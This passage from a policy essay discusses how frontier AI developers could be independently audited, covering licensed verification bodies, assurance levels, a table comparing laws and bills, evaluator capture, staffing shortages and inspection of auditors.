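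Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER AI Act a meaningful step but thinks it lacks truly independent verification and a duty to keep records as events happen. The complaint about record-keeping fits OpenAI's records of the break-in, which had gaps that a licensed evaluator couldn't have filled either.

### Licensed verifiers and levels of assurance

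Several of these laws and bills rely on independent verification organisations, or IVOs. An IVO is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. In the design that Kalkar and colleagues propose, an assessment would go roughly like this:

1. The IVO writes a plan before testing begins. It names the exact version of the system, the question, the methods and the evidence it needs.
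2. An oversight body, which does no evaluations itself, checks that the request for access is proportionate.
3. If the developer objects, it proposes an alternative. An outside arbitrator makes a binding decision if they can't agree.
4. The IVO reports what passed, what failed and what it couldn't assess. "Insufficient evidence" is an acceptable result.
5. The developer fixes the problems or disputes them, and the IVO tests again.

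Binding arbitration is the biggest change from current practice, since Transluce, for example, cannot appeal to anyone outside OpenAI. The "insufficient evidence" result is also useful because it stops a developer from withholding records in order to pass.

Audits can also vary greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe only what access the evaluator gets.

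At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer, and its conclusions mostly concern a particular system. This is the best that current practice achieves, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the developer's statements and looks more widely at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-3 the auditor would assume even less, and at AAL-4 it could rule out significant deception by the developer.

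The levels would help customers and regulators compare audits that would otherwise look alike. They also expose a weakness in any law that requires an "independent audit" without specifying how thorough it must be, because a developer could comply by buying the least thorough one available.

### Who still chooses and pays

The table sorts the measures by who would make each decision. A dash marks a point that remains unclear.

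| | Selection and pay | Scope and methods | Access | Use of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AEF-1 and the open letter (voluntary)** | Developer, but pay can't depend on findings | Evaluator | Developer, which should match its senior risk staff's access | Evaluator, with limited redactions |
| **EU Code of Practice (voluntary)** | Developer, if the evaluator is qualified and independent | The Code sets the risks | Developer, under the Code's standards | Developer reports to the AI Office |
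| **European Commission's own evaluations** | Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| **Illinois SB 315 (from 2028)** | Apparently the developer, if the auditor is financially independent | The law sets the subject, catastrophic risk | — | — |
| **California SB 813 (designation by 2028)** | Developer, which need not hire anyone | Evaluator must document its methods | — | — |
| **FRONTIER AI Act (bill)** | Apparently the developer, from a licensed list | The bill sets the subject; CAISI would develop standards | — | — |
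| **Plan by Kalkar and colleagues** | Fund administrator, with compulsory fees from developers | Evaluator, under an approved plan | Evaluator requests it; an arbitrator settles disputes | Evaluator reports to the oversight body; developer can't suppress findings |

Most of these measures restrict who can be an evaluator but still let the developer choose among them. They protect somewhat against incompetent evaluators, but little against lenient ones. A developer can look for a lenient evaluator among licensed bodies as easily as among unlicensed ones, and Gujarat's auditors were dishonest despite being certified.

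Only the Commission's own evaluations and the plan by Kalkar and colleagues clearly prevent the developer from choosing its evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could do the same. Neither that body nor the pooled fund exists yet.

### Minimal compliance

A company that lets evaluators in only because the law requires it might do the minimum and refuse the extra days and fuller transcripts that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research. Its lawyers might also sit in on every interview.

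Evaluators might also do only the minimum. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise", and Kalkar and colleagues expect commercial pressure to reduce evaluations to short checklists. Such checklists are cheap and easy to defend in court, but they are unlikely to reveal anything new.

DeAngelo's formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a friendly, voluntary evaluator finds 80% of flaws but reports only 40% of those, so the public hears about 32%. Under a mandate, the developer might be less helpful, so the evaluator finds only 50% of flaws, but because it is more independent, it reports 90% of those. The public then hears about 45%, while the developer learns of only 50% instead of 80%. If the developer would have fixed most of the flaws it learned about in private, the mandate could leave the model less safe even though the public knew more.

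These figures are invented, but they show that a mandate needs to protect access as well as independence. Arbitration would help, since what the evaluator could see would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. Defining duties by the question to answer, instead of by a list of tests, would make it harder to comply by merely completing a checklist. A mandate needn't replace voluntary work. Anthropic could still invite METR to look at its monitors in addition to an annual audit, just as companies with compulsory financial audits hire consultants to find problems early.

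Goodwill isn't very dependable, because developers can end voluntary arrangements when they become inconvenient. The developers most in need of an evaluation may also be the least likely to invite one. Poppo and Zenger found that detailed contracts and good relationships tend to go together, so rules don't necessarily destroy cooperation.

Infrequent audits also allow minimal compliance. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading developer's releases at about two months. At that rate, an annual audit of one release would miss the other five that year, and an audit every six months would miss two out of three. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits of slow-changing things, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions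 changed.

### Capture of the licensing body

A developer that can't choose its evaluator may try to influence whoever can, for example by lobbying for a narrow definition of risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Governments shouldn't halt a product over trivial faults, so a high threshold has a purpose. But if it also set the scope of evaluations, evaluators would have little reason to examine more common harms.

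The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Connecticut's help with civil cases could have this effect, since an injured person might have to argue against an official-looking certificate that the company had arranged for itself.

Capture could also be political. A Department of Commerce that licenses evaluators could reject one that embarrassed a favoured company, or approve one that shared the government's opinions. Existing evaluators could also capture the process by setting standards that newcomers can't meet. Many of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that would be obvious candidates for accreditation, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the subject best, which is a good reason to consult them but not to let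 them decide alone.

Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing the powers among several bodies. Legislators would decide which systems need an evaluation, a standards body would set the criteria, and an oversight body would approve evaluators. The evaluators would produce evidence, and regulators or courts would decide what to do about it. Capturing one of these bodies would be less useful, although a developer with enough lobbyists could try to influence several. The arrangement would also be slow to build, and involving more bodies would create more opportunities for delay while a new model is waiting for release.

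### Too few people

These standards and laws can't work without competent evaluators. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent AI verification, interviewed people in the business for *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* The interviews describe clients who can't tell which firms are capable. Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, said that testing agents repeatably was very difficult and that no hard standards existed for sufficient testing. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, said that being a purely independent evaluator was "nearly impossible" for now.

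Regular assessments would need fewer people than one might expect. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years. If five developers each needed an assessment of that size twice a year, the work would take 20 people full-time. Covering all four of the risk areas that Brundage and colleagues want audits to examine (misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects) at the same depth would take about 80. That is a small team for an accounting firm, but a large one for a new field in which developers compete for the same staff.

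Illinois and California have allowed until 2028, which gives evaluators some time to train people. Kalkar and colleagues would license each organisation only for the work it can do, and let specialists combine under a lead organisation that stays accountable. This is better than waiting for firms that can do everything. Stricter independence rules would worsen the shortage of qualified people in the short run. For example, Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, which would keep some of the most experienced candidates out for a while.

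### Oversight of the auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited assurance services and would benefit from strict accreditation rules, but the question is fair, because a licence shows that an evaluator was competent when it applied without showing whether its latest report was any good.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that inspects financial audit firms. It would be a non-profit with the power to withdraw accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Kalkar and colleagues propose that inspectors review a random sample of evaluations, along with the highest-stakes ones and those that draw credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and could lose its licence after repeated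 failures. The 46% rate of deficiencies that inspectors found in American financial audits suggests that inspection wouldn't guarantee good work, but it can reveal how common deficiencies are.

Inspectors will find clean reports as hard to judge as everyone else does. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which test their staff on simulated cases, sometimes mixed in with real ones so that staff can't tell them apart. AI evaluators could be tested similarly, on models with known flaws planted in them. If an evaluator found 14 of 20 planted flaws and reported 12, then d (the share of flaws it found) would be 0.7, r (the share of those it reported) about 0.86, and q (the share of all the flaws it reported) 0.6. This would be the first real measurement of these quantities for an AI evaluator, but it would cover only the kinds of flaw that were planted.
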